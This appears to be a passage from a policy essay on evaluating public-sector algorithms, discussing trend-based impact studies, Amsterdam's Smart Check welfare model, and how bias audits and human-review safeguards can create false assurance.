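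Evaluators can reduce these problems by studying the trend over many months and comparing it with similar cases that the change didn't affect, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did in Allegheny County. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes its trend-based methods as strong, but less robust than a randomised trial. Even careful studies of this kind usually measure the combined effect of several changes. If an agency introduces an audit, a new model and more staff in the same month, evaluators can't tell from the trend which of them helped.

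### The argument from false assurance

Some critics think safeguards can do harm by making people trust a system they should reject. In Amsterdam, for example, after the reweighted model passed its bias test, the project's manager, Paul de Koning, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had also approved the project.

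The strongest critics weren't reassured. The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, told the city in March 2022 to stop, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and checking everyone's data was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, said it had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". A bias test could not have resolved either objection, because neither was about a gap in error rates.

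Official claims about a system can also remain published after the evidence no longer supports them. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still says that the model can judge better than staff which applications deserve investigation. A reader who didn't know about the pilot would think the city had abandoned a successful system.

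Whether the harm from false assurance outweighs the safeguards' benefits depends on how the organisation acts on that assurance. Suppose an agency handles 15,000 cases. Its system decides 10,000 and gets 5% wrong, and staff decide the other 5,000 and get 2% wrong, for a total of 600 errors. The agency then adds safeguards and, reassured by them, gives all 15,000 cases to the system. If the safeguards reduce the system's error rate to 3.5%, there will be 525 errors, so people are better off on average despite the expansion. If the safeguards have no effect, there will be 750.

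The harm in that example comes from managers trusting safeguards that don't work. *READY or Not* cites research on this problem in required human oversight, which can give false assurance when reviewers aren't able to do the checking. It proposes measuring how often reviewers succeed, or at least stating the assumed rate, and reporting it with the system's other results. An agency that knows its reviewers catch 20% of errors is less likely to give them 5,000 more cases.

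Agencies that don't use safeguards can also be wrongly confident in their systems. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam suspended its system only after journalists had tested it. Amsterdam's officials, by contrast, had decided to judge their pilot on whether the model was free of bias and whether it did better than caseworkers. They could show neither, which gave them a reason to stop that was hard to dismiss.
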